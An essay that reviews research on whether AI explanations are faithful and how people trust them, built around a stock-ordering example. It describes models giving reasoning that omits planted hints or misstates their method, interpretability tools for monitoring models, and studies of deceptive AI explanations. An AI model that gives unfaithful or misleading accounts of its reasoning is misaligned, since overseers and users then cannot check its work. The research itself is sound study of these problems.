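Hints planted in multiple-choice questions are artificial, and rates from 2025 models may not apply to stock orders, but they suggest how little to infer from an omission. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that last March's sale pushed up the order, and that the assistant would mention the sale in 25% of the cases where it had. The rationale doesn't mention it. The probability of this omission is 0.75 if the sale pushed up the order and 1 if it didn't. Bayes' rule therefore lowers her estimate from 50% to 0.375 / (0.375 + 0.5), or about 43%.

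A model can also misdescribe its method when nobody has planted anything. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used two routes in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

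The model probably learned to add by one process and learned to explain addition from texts in which people describe carrying. The researchers traced the routes through a simplified stand-in for the model, so their account may be incomplete, but it plainly differs from the one the model gave. The schoolbook account is still a good reason to believe the answer, because anyone can follow it and arrive at 95. It is verifiable but not faithful, like the order-book reference that a separate program looked up after the forecast. An argument for option (A) that leaves out the pattern in the examples doesn't help the reader check the answer in this way.

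Newer models may write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that reading the chain of thought of its model GPT-6 Astra helps an overseer catch problems less than reading that of its GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither result repeats the hint experiment. A model that writes less may also misstate less, but the more it can do without writing, the more of the cause its written rationale can leave out.

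### Whether models can report on themselves

Sarkar's argument may be too strong. He reasons that if a model has no access to information about how it produced an answer, its explanation cannot reflect that information. That surely follows, but the premise isn't entirely true. Modern language models are transformers, and a transformer writing an explanation draws on internal values computed for all the earlier text, including the question and its own answer. It may therefore have access to some information about how it produced the answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether models use this information.

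In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues found some evidence that a model can have information about itself that its behaviour does not reveal. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as whether its answer would be an even number. They trained a second model to predict the first, using records of what the first model did. The first model predicted itself more accurately, although both had learned from the same behaviour. The advantage appeared only on simple tasks.

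*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a late-2025 paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, reports evidence that models can introspect on their internal states. The researchers recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, added that pattern while the model was processing something unrelated, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It rarely reported an injection when there had been none.

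Song, Hu and Mahowald, by contrast, found no sign of self-knowledge in an area where one might expect it (*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, 2025). They asked 21 open models which of two sentences was better, and compared the replies with the probabilities that the models assigned to the sentences. If a model could consult its own probabilities, its replies should match them better than they match those of a similar model, but the study found no such difference.

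These results are compatible, since a model may have access to some of its internal states and not to others. None of the experiments comes close to showing that a model can list the causes of a complicated decision. Naming an injected concept one time in five is remarkable for a text generator, but that success rate would be poor for a manager who wanted to know why the assistant had ordered 400 bags of compost.

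### Reading internal activity as text

Instead of relying on the model's own account, researchers can also examine its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for each piece of text. According to Anthropic, part of this activity in Claude works as a kind of workspace, with contents that do not appear in the output. The numbers are hard to translate into something people can read.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model as a pair. One receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other tries to reconstruct the activation's numbers from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, on the assumption that a description that makes this possible must contain much of the information in the activation. A score of 0 means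 the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. The pair scores between 0.3 and 0.4 after preliminary training on text summaries, and between 0.6 and 0.8 after full training.

This procedure does not require the description to be true, or even readable. In practice the descriptions are readable but contain made-up details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, a description might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the themes were usually right even when the details were wrong, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words.

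The researchers also tested some descriptions by intervening in the model. Claude Opus 4.6 normally rhymed a line of verse ending in "grab it" with "rabbit", and the description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, then converted the edited description back into numbers and used them to adjust the model's activations. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. This is decent evidence that the description captured something that influenced the output, though the failures suggest that it didn't capture the whole plan.

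Such descriptions seem most useful as leads. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. That led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English but were paired with replies still in the original language. These faulty records explained the behavior much better than the descriptions did, and anyone with access could inspect them.

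*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) presents a system that writes example texts that should strongly activate a given internal pattern, instead of describing the pattern. A researcher can check an example by running it through the original model to see whether it activates the pattern. The examples activated 89% of a set of known internal features that Feng had held back from training. A person still has to work out what the examples have in common, and could make a mistake in doing so.

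Lindsey reports that, as of December 2026, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activity into text looks tractable. Anthropic uses tools of this kind to build monitors for its products, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The tools also require access to the inside of the model, while the wholesaler's manager, like most people who read an AI's reasons, can see only what is on the screen.

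### Catching a false reason from outside

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, ask what someone in her position can learn from a system's answers and reasons alone. They compare the system to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour. Since this is illegal, he gives another reason, such as their white shoes.

The proof assumes that the bouncer's reason is true of the person (she really is wearing white shoes) and consistent with the decision. It also assumes that the reason works as a rule, so anyone else in white shoes would get the same treatment. Even then, one decision with one reason cannot expose a lie. The dishonest provider decides using the forbidden feature, then finds an innocent rule that gives the same result for this person and presents that rule as the explanation.

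It is easy to find a legitimate rule under which a particular guest would be refused. If a bouncer may legitimately consider three yes-or-no features, there are eight possible kinds of guest and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for admitting or refusing each kind. Any given guest would be refused under half of these rules, or 128. She cannot tell from her refusal alone whether the bouncer applied one of them or decided on other grounds.

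Looking at more cases can expose a bouncer who hides his real reasons. If two guests are alike in every legitimate respect and only one gets in, something else must have made the difference. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair, and prove that at least one possible pair exists whenever the hidden features affect any decision. To see how hard such pairs are to find, they trained 30 small neural networks to judge credit risk from a German dataset of 1,000 bank customers. They treated four features as forbidden: employment, sex and status, age, and being a foreigner. They then gave customers other customers' values for these features and kept everything else the same.

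Replacing all four changed the network's decision in 4.25% of tests, and replacing only sex and status changed it in 0.27%. Le Merrer and Trédan calculate that a user would need 160 test pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident of catching the deception. The usual formula, ln 0.01 / ln(1 − *p*) for a detection rate *p*, gives about 106 and 1,700 instead. Both calculations require more loan applications than an ordinary customer will make.

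Cruder discrimination is easier to catch. Suppose a club admits 50% of one group and 40% of another, and that everyone it admits from the second group would also have been admitted as a member of the first. Then 10% of matched pairs will conflict, and by the same formula 44 pairs are enough. But the provider can make even this discrimination hard to detect by limiting how many questions anyone may ask. Lipson, in *Facebook blocks users from checking how multiple adverts target them*, found that Facebook restricts use of the feature that explains its ads. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that users could pool their observations, as researchers did when they ran 43 Uber accounts to study surge pricing. They also suggest that cryptographic checks might one day prove a reason genuine.

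All of these methods need a stated reason that rules something out. If the bouncer says he refused a guest for wearing white shoes, letting in another guest with white shoes contradicts his reason. If he says "house policy", no later guest can contradict him, because a house policy might admit one person and refuse another for any number of reasons. Le Merrer and Trédan acknowledge that their test fails in this case. A reason that does not imply the decision carries no information about it, and comparing cases will not reveal a deception.

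The manager can check an explanation more easily than the guest can, since she sees three hundred orders in a morning. If the screen read "last March's sales plus 10%", a single order could refute it: last March's sales were 580, so the order should be 638, not 400. If it read "because sales rose last March", she would need to find two products with similar histories and opposite orders, and the developer could still reply that they differed in some other way. If it reads "based on historical patterns", she can compare all three hundred orders and never find a contradiction, because the phrase fits even an order that the shelf limit determined. Facebook's remark that there may be other reasons makes its explanations similarly hard to refute.

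This gives developers an incentive to print only the generic phrase. A company that prints specific reasons will sometimes print false ones, and its customers will catch some of them, so it may receive more complaints about its explanations than a company with a worse system that prints only the generic phrase.

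## How people respond to reasons without evidence

A developer who shows only a generic phrase such as "based on historical patterns" may get fewer complaints, and also more trust if people trust an answer more whenever it comes with a reason. Psychologists call a sentence placebic when it has the form of an explanation but tells its reader nothing new. This phrase comes close, since the manager could have guessed that a stock forecast uses past data. Many papers on explainable AI cite experiments in which placebic sentences worked, but these experiments are weaker evidence than their reputation suggests. There is better evidence that detailed reasons for wrong answers mislead people.

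### The copier experiment

The idea goes back to *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz. A researcher approached 120 people who were about to use a library photocopier and asked to go first, with either five pages or 20. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which is true of anybody at a copier. These are the shares who agreed:

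| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five pages | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| 20 pages | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people often respond to small requests automatically. A request followed by "because" fits a familiar pattern, so they agree without considering the reason given. A twenty-page request is inconvenient enough that they listen, and then only the real reason helps. The groups who heard the small request had only about 15 people each, so the increase from 60% to 93% amounts to five people.

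In a partial replication, *Mindlessness or Mindfulness* (1985), Folkes questioned whether people comply with requests without thinking about the reason given. She found that people at a copier were more willing to let someone go first for a reason outside the asker's control, such as feeling ill, than for one within it, such as not wanting to wait. They must have taken in the reason to make that distinction. However, people may still overlook an empty reason while noticing a rude one.

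Letting a stranger go first is also a courtesy. The person at the copier isn't being asked to accept an answer that could be wrong, and loses a few minutes at most, whereas the manager may end up with 400 units of compost that nobody wants. People may not extend the same courtesy to software. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) cites an experiment by Liu (2021) in which placebic explanations increased trust when people thought a human had given them, but not when they thought a machine had. It cites a similar result for online moderation, where placebic explanations made human moderators, but not AI ones, seem less biased.

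### Empty reasons on a screen

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) adapted the copier experiment to an app. Thirty people used a mock-up to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten read how the app supposedly used the mother's details to calculate her calories, and how certain each recommendation was.

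Two of the ten people who received no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations. Nine people who received placebic explanations, which contain no real information, agreed, as did all ten who received real explanations. More people agreed strongly in the group with real explanations than in the placebic group. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other two groups did.

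Eiband and colleagues only describe these results, because the groups were too small for statistical tests to be much use. If four of the 20 people in the first two groups would have chosen the salad whatever they read, all four would still have landed in the same group about 9% of the time. The placebic version also gave people more than an empty reason. It promised that they would get the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm", and the people without explanations apparently never saw that promise. The four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may simply have believed the promise.

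Ooge, Kato and Verbert, in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, found no placebo effect in an experiment of similar size. Their 37 teenagers used Wiski, a website that recommends maths exercises. Students who read that the site had chosen an exercise "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated" trusted it no more than students who read no reason, and their median ratings of its competence and integrity were the lowest of the three groups. A real explanation, with a chart of how many attempts other students had needed, raised combined trust scores above those of the other two groups, but did not clearly raise the answers to a single direct question about trust. With 12 or 13 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the empty reason.

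A larger experiment suggests that the effect depends on the reader. In *The Drawback of Insight*, Pias, Akter and colleagues (2024) showed about 225 people 60 blurred photographs, each with an AI's label. The label came with no reason, an empty reason ("This is a trophy because it looks like a trophy"), or a real reason that described the object's shape and colour. People who were less comfortable with technology agreed with the labels more when there was no reason. So did people high in neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other unpleasant emotions. Conscientiousness made no clear difference.

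Pias and colleagues do not report that placebic explanations (empty reasons) strongly increased agreement overall, although Shymanski and colleagues cite their study as showing this. They report that for each extra point of comfort with technology, measured with a single question, agreement with labels that had an empty reason rose by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale relative to labels with no reason. Greater agreement may also have been the better response, since 80% of the labels were right and the analysis does not separate right labels from wrong ones.

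Two further experiments used nearly the same words as the stock-ordering assistant, though to study other questions. Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Right, No Matter Why*, asked 300 people how sure they were that various health claims were true or false, then showed them an AI's verdict and let them revise their ratings. In the "no explanation" condition, the verdict began "Based on the data collected by the system", which is in effect a generic rationale. Half of these verdicts were wrong, but more than half of people moved their ratings towards them. The researchers conclude that getting a suggestion at all often mattered more than what kind it was. Every verdict included the opening phrase, so the experiment cannot show whether the phrase itself had any effect.

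In the other experiment, Fan, Zhang and Yuan's *When AI Persuades* (2026), the plainest explanation for an answer was that the model chose it "based on patterns it has learned from historical data". In nearly every subject area, people trusted explanations of this kind less than explanations that cited sources and statistics. They seem to notice how little the phrase tells them when they also see a fuller explanation. The manager sees the same phrase on every line and has nothing fuller to compare it with.

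These experiments give little reason to think that an empty phrase makes people trust software much more. The only experiment to report a clear placebo effect on trust had ten people per group and used an explanation that also contained a promise. The number 400 probably influences the manager far more than the four words beside it.

### Satisfied readers who learn nothing

An empty reason could still do harm if it satisfies people and they stop looking for a better one. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, 189 people learned to choose the age at which imaginary Americans should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. They practised on ten cases and saw the best age after each. A third got no explanation. A third read an empty one, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". The rest read what Shymanski and colleagues call actionable explanations, for example that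 someone likely to live a long time should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then worked through ten more cases without help.

In this test, people who had read actionable explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 2.87 years for people who had read no explanations and 3.05 for people who had read placebic ones. The difference between the actionable and placebic groups was statistically significant, but the difference between the actionable group and the group without explanations was not (p = 0.07), although the actionable group earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy. The placebic group and the group without explanations performed equivalently, meaning that the researchers could rule out a difference of more than half a year in either direction.

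Shymanski and colleagues conclude that people found the empty ("placebic") explanations as satisfying as the useful ones, but only one of their three measures, satisfaction with the AI agent itself, supports this. The data for the other two, satisfaction with the practice session and how much the explanations seemed to help, established neither a difference nor an equivalence. The empty explanations also left people no more satisfied with their practice than no explanations did, contrary to the researchers' prediction. People who made smaller errors tended to be more satisfied with the practice, so the ratings may partly reflect how well people thought they were doing.

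*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), an earlier study by the same team, used chess puzzles. When someone made a wrong move in practice, the program showed the right one. Some people saw only the move, some also read "This move is the most advantageous", and others read a real reason, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn" (a fork attacks two pieces at once). People scored higher if they solved a puzzle quickly and in few moves.

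People given empty (placebic) reasons did significantly better during practice than people given none. When the help stopped, their average score fell by 21%, while the score of the group without reasons fell by 7% and that of the group given real reasons rose by 2%. Perhaps the empty reasons encouraged people to copy the program's moves without working out why they were good. If so, a manager could become quicker at approving orders without getting better at judging them. But the researchers discarded more than four in ten of the test attempts as unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes, and the group without reasons did not differ significantly from the others in the test. Satisfaction did not differ between any of the groups either. The researchers suspect that the explanations irritated people because most of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

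### Reasons that look wrong

Unlike an empty reason, one that looks plainly bad gives the reader something to object to. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) tested such reasons in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*. Sixty students watched a simulated system label photographs as cats or dogs. The labels were 95% accurate for some students and 70% accurate for others. One version highlighted the parts a person would use, such as the ears and snout. Another highlighted the background or a nondescript patch of fur, and a third highlighted nothing.

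Students who saw the irrelevant highlights later gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy than students who saw none, although both groups had watched it make the same proportion of mistakes. The sensible highlights did not raise the estimates. Ooge and colleagues count this as a study of placebo explanations, and its results do seem to contradict those from the nutrition app. But a highlight on the tree behind a cat isn't empty, because it indicates that the system looked at the wrong thing. It could even be faithful, since a real classifier might well rely on the background. In that case, a faithful explanation would have made people underrate an accurate system.

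*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) also found that explanations never raised the trust people reported. They lowered it for a classifier that was right 97% of the time and made no difference for one that was right 3% of the time, apparently because the second classifier's answers were so bad that no explanation could make people trust it more.

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) tested what they call bogus explanations, which sound plausible but have nothing to do with how the AI reached its answer. Eighty people guessed whether old Eurovision Song Contest entries had finished first or last. They then saw an AI's predictions, half of which were right, and could change their guesses. Half the participants also read a reason that ChatGPT had built around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

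Seven of the 40 people who read bogus reasons changed at least one guess to match the AI, compared with ten of the 40 who read none. Yet the people who read the reasons reported slightly more trust in the AI, on a questionnaire that only 31 of the 80 completed. Neither difference was statistically significant. Very few people in either group changed their minds because they had already committed to a guess, which left little room for the reasons to have an effect. Most of those who commented on the reasons found them at least somewhat plausible. Some reasons included praise for the singer's delivery, but nobody pointed out that the AI had supposedly worked only from the artist, country and lyrics.

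### Detailed reasons for wrong answers

Spillner's participants had heard a clip of each song and had their own opinions. Other experiments have asked about matters that most people know less about. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing*, asked 1,192 people to rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then judged each statement, getting about half of them wrong, and people could revise their ratings. Some saw only the AI's verdict, while others also read an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model.

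A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these shifts substantially, by a further 0.32 and 0.72 points. The verdict alone accounted for about 70% of the total shift, which fits what Sergeeva and colleagues found with health claims. Explanations persuaded people less about false headlines when the conclusion did not follow from the reason, so readers were paying some attention to the content.

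The researchers selected GPT-3's better explanations, so its ordinary output might have persuaded people less. The trivia part of the experiment also contains a mistake. One printed example treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that black boxes are orange as a deception, when black boxes are in fact orange. The results for headlines do not depend on this item, but it raises some doubt about the rest of the trivia.

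Fan and colleagues gave 205 people 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on. About 65% of the time they named the explanation, and in those cases trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. Fan and colleagues conclude that people who rely on a persuasive explanation cannot tell when the answer is wrong.

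That probably overstates it. People who recognised a wrong answer from their own knowledge would often have named that knowledge as their basis, which excludes their ratings from the comparison. The remaining ratings come disproportionately from people who hadn't noticed the error. Across all the ratings, wrong answers scored about 0.37 points lower than right ones on a seven-point scale, which is still a small difference.

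Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, deliberately chose people who could not check the answers. They gave high-school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with a language model's answers, half of which were correct. Each of the experiment's five versions had 25 participants. People who saw only the answer judged it correct 57.3% of the time, compared with 66.0% for those who also saw an explanation in favor of it.

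Palod and colleagues call such explanations persuasive but not informative. Their figures only partly support this. The explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 75%, and acceptance of wrong answers from about 53% to about 58%. But their measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest when people saw no explanation (47.3%, against 43.9% with one). Each version produced only about 200 judgements, so gaps of four or five points could easily be due to chance.

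A fifth group read arguments both for and against the answer. They accepted no more answers than people who saw the answer alone, and 40.9% of the answers they accepted were wrong, the lowest rate in the study. They still judged only 60.4% of the answers correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Reading an opposing argument may make people more careful, but it doesn't replace being able to check the answer.

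Language models may be subject to the same effect. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used them as stand-ins for human readers. It found that added text raised the models' stated confidence but not their accuracy, whether or not the text fitted the case.

### Stakes and expertise

In the copier experiment, the empty reason stopped working when the favour became larger. If people responded to software the same way, they would see through generic phrases wherever a mistake would be serious. Eiband and colleagues suggested testing this with high-risk decisions such as medical ones, but none of these experiments does so. At worst, their participants would lose a small bonus or give an imaginary mother the wrong lunch. Higher pay did make people more careful in the maze experiments, but they always had the maze in front of them and could solve it themselves.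 Higher stakes give people a motive to check an explanation, but they still can't check it without the data.

People can trust wrong answers more than right ones even on serious subjects. Fan and colleagues found this in biology and medicine (5.10 against 4.76) and in business (5.07 against 4.56). In mathematics, history and law, people trusted wrong answers less than right ones, by a point or more. No patient's health depended on these ratings, so people might take more care in a hospital. Trust also varied with difficulty. On easy questions, wrong answers scored 3.69 and right ones 4.98, while on hard questions wrong answers scored slightly higher. People need the most help with hard questions, but on those they could not use the explanations to tell right answers from wrong ones.

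Knowing the subject helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, but only if they really know it. When people in Fan's study relied on their own knowledge, they rated wrong answers 4.47 and right answers 5.76, a far larger gap than when they relied on the explanation. People with a bachelor's degree also marked wrong answers down more than people with less formal education did. But in the headline experiment, Danry and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a story were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation. People who did better on a test of resisting quick, intuitive answers were not clearly better protected either.

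Experience with AI only sometimes helps people reject its wrong answers. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined cases where the AI disagreed with a person's first choice. People without experience of AI who read a written explanation switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so its correctness made little difference. For experienced people, the rates were 51.1% and 36.9%. But when the explanation was a bar chart, experienced people switched more often when the AI was wrong (59.0%) than when it was right (53.0%). They may have been less wary of something that looked like data than of fluent text.

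The warehouse manager probably has the useful kind of expertise. After several years of selling compost, she may find 400 units odd for March whatever reason is printed beside it. A specific but false reason, such as "because sales rose last March without a promotion", could even help her notice the mistake, because she remembers the half-price sale. A new colleague covering for her in his first week doesn't remember the sale and might find the false reason convincing. If the developer cannot make the specific reasons accurate, the generic phrase may be safer to show him, since it probably adds less to his trust in the number.

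## What changes when people can see the evidence

A new colleague covering for the manager would do better with the last three March sales figures than with any stated reason, provided he reads and understands them. Many experiments don't check whether participants read or understand the evidence they are shown. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish between suspecting that an answer needs checking, checking it, and acting on the result. They add that people can try to check an answer and still miss the error. All 18 studies in their table examine reliance, but only six examine checking and two examine suspicion.

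In three experiments from 2025 and 2026, people were given evidence they could check an AI's answers against. In one, most people ignored the evidence, and in another, most read it, probably because of where the researchers had put it.

### Links that most people ignore

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot got right. An invented AI called Theta answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. The answer appeared alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three web links, or with both. The links led to real and relevant pages, which were mostly accurate. These are the shares of people who gave the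 same answer as the AI:

| | Answer only | Explanation | Links | Explanation and links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| AI wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

People who saw only the AI's answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the questions had tempting wrong answers. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Adding links instead of an explanation raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, but people who had links still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers.

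Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link to the evidence, though each had links for four of the eight questions. Another 45 clicked every time. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't click. Those who clicked also spent about twice as long on a question, 2.11 minutes compared with 1.08. People chose whether to click, so part of the difference may come from the sort of person who does.

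The 37.0% is low, since people who had opened a mostly accurate page about the question still accepted the AI's wrong answer 63% of the time. Some of the links led to long reference pages, such as the CIA's entry on Brazil, where a reader still has to find the relevant number and work out what follows from it.

People were also less likely to ask a follow-up question after reading an explanation. When the AI was right and gave no links, 71.4% of people who saw only the answer wrote one, compared with 28.2% of people who also read an explanation. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that links make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete without helping people evaluate it.

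Some explanations accidentally helped people catch errors. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, put the share at just under half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, and the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, the result fits Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help when they let people check the answer, since anyone who noticed the two population figures could divide one by the other.

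Showing links without an explanation isn't always the better design. Adding an explanation to the links raised people's accuracy by 6.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 when the AI was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, adding the explanation would produce more right answers overall once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. Most current systems would easily exceed that on questions like these. But this calculation treats accepting a wrong answer as no worse than rejecting a right one, and in many jobs accepting a wrong answer is much worse.

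### Evidence in the same window

In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence*, 208 participants assessed eight claims. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, the AI's certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that participants could open to see the documents the AI had used. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and the third read only a restatement of the verdict and certainty, such as "The AI system has judged this claim to be False, with 31% certainty".

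This time 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In the group with the restatement, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with written explanations. The restatement is nearly as empty as "based on historical patterns", but it seems to have led people to open the documents, which were one click away, rather than satisfying them.

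The type of explanation made no clear difference to how much people relied on the AI. They used its wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time when they read an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% when they read about the AI's certainty, and 35.5% when they read the restatement. With about 70 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of a few points.

These rates are not comparable with the ones in Kim's experiment, although they look much better. Kim's participants had to choose one of two answers, while the fact-checkers could choose to "do more research" instead of using the AI's verdict if they were unsure. The experiment shows that people will read evidence when it is short and close at hand, but it cannot show how much the documents reduced overreliance, because everyone had them.

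In an early version of the task, people judged whether each claim was true, with no time limit. The first three people to try it mostly read the two short documents and paid little attention to the AI, apparently because they had little need for its verdict. The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the AI's verdict, and set a limit of five minutes per claim. A manager who can see three March sales figures might also have little need for an AI's verdict.

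The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this experiment as a chapter, so the two publications count as one result.

### Passages, whole documents and an AI's argument

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set a task similar to the manager's. They gave 162 people tables of answers, such as where a study took place and what it found, that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. People marked each of 15 answers as correct or incorrect. About 70% were correct, and the researchers produced the rest by asking the model for plausible wrong answers.

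One group could open the full article, and accepted 71.5% of the answers. Another could open the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, and accepted 64.7%. A third could open only a language model's explanation, and accepted 86.5%. A perfect checker would have accepted about 70%.

Overall accuracy was similar, at 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8%, and the differences were not statistically significant. But the groups made different mistakes. Acceptance and accuracy together are enough to calculate roughly how many right and wrong answers each group accepted:

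| | Full article | Passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |

People who read the explanation hardly ever rejected a right answer, but they failed to catch most of the wrong ones. Their overall accuracy held up only because most of the answers were right. They also trusted the AI that extracted the answers more than the other two groups did (5.4 on a seven-point scale, against 4.1 and 4.3), although all three groups rated their supporting information about equally trustworthy.

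However, the explanation had an unfair advantage. The researchers prompted the language model to "justify why this answer is appropriate" but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Participants had good reason to treat the text as a second opinion, when it was closer to a one-sided argument. The model sometimes argued against a wrong answer despite the prompt, and the researchers left those explanations in. A model asked to look for errors might have helped people find more of them.

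People who read the passages had the opposite problem and rejected about one in six of the right answers, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain enough to confirm one. Irons and colleagues found that the kind of support made no difference to accuracy on simple answers, such as a location. On answers that drew on several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to the animal, people with the full article did better than people with the explanation. They also did somewhat better than people with the passages, but that difference could be due to chance.

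This experiment cannot show how many people would look at the evidence on their own, because Irons and colleagues discarded the results for any article where a participant had not opened enough of the supporting information. They also replaced participants who opened too little of it for two or more articles.

### Why the results differ

Kim's participants clicked on a link about a quarter of the time, while most of the fact-checkers opened everything. *Show me the evidence* offers several reasons for the difference. Its documents were in the same window, its explanations pointed to particular parts of them, and people may have taken fact-checking more seriously than trivia. The reason about explanations is doubtful because the group given only a restatement opened the most documents. The one about seriousness is also doubtful because people in an earlier experiment on health questions clicked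 only about 7% of the time. That leaves the placement of the evidence, which also fits the maze experiments, where people checked more when checking was easy. But nobody has yet compared evidence in the same window with evidence behind a link on the same task.

Being watched may also affect how often people click on sources. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud on a video call. These participants clicked on sources 63.8% of the time.

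The other important difference is whether people read anything besides an argument for the answer. Irons's explanation group had nothing else to read, and most of Kim's participants read nothing else even when they had links. In both studies, explanations made people accept more wrong answers. The verdict explanations in *Show me the evidence* were also arguments for the AI's answer, but they didn't clearly increase overreliance. Most people who read them had also opened at least one of the documents, so they could notice when an explanation misrepresented what they had read. One wrote that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic".

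A written argument for an answer seems most dangerous when it is the only thing people read. Adding a link that few people open does little to change that. In Kim's experiment, the explanation raised agreement with wrong answers by 4.6 points without links and by 8.7 points with them.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested evidence that is closer to a sales record, using data about visits to an online shop. A chatbot might report that 31.3% of a group of shoppers abandoned their baskets, and a panel would show that this is the difference between the 67.3% who had put something in a basket and the 36% who had reached the checkout. In two experiments with 90 people each, some participants saw this kind of panel, some saw the computer code behind the claims, and others saw only the claims.

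When every claim was correct, people who saw the panels rated them as more accurate than people who saw no explanation did. When some claims were wrong, people who saw the panels rated the wrong claims as less accurate than either of the other groups did. The code also contained the calculations, but someone who can't program would struggle to find the right line and follow it.

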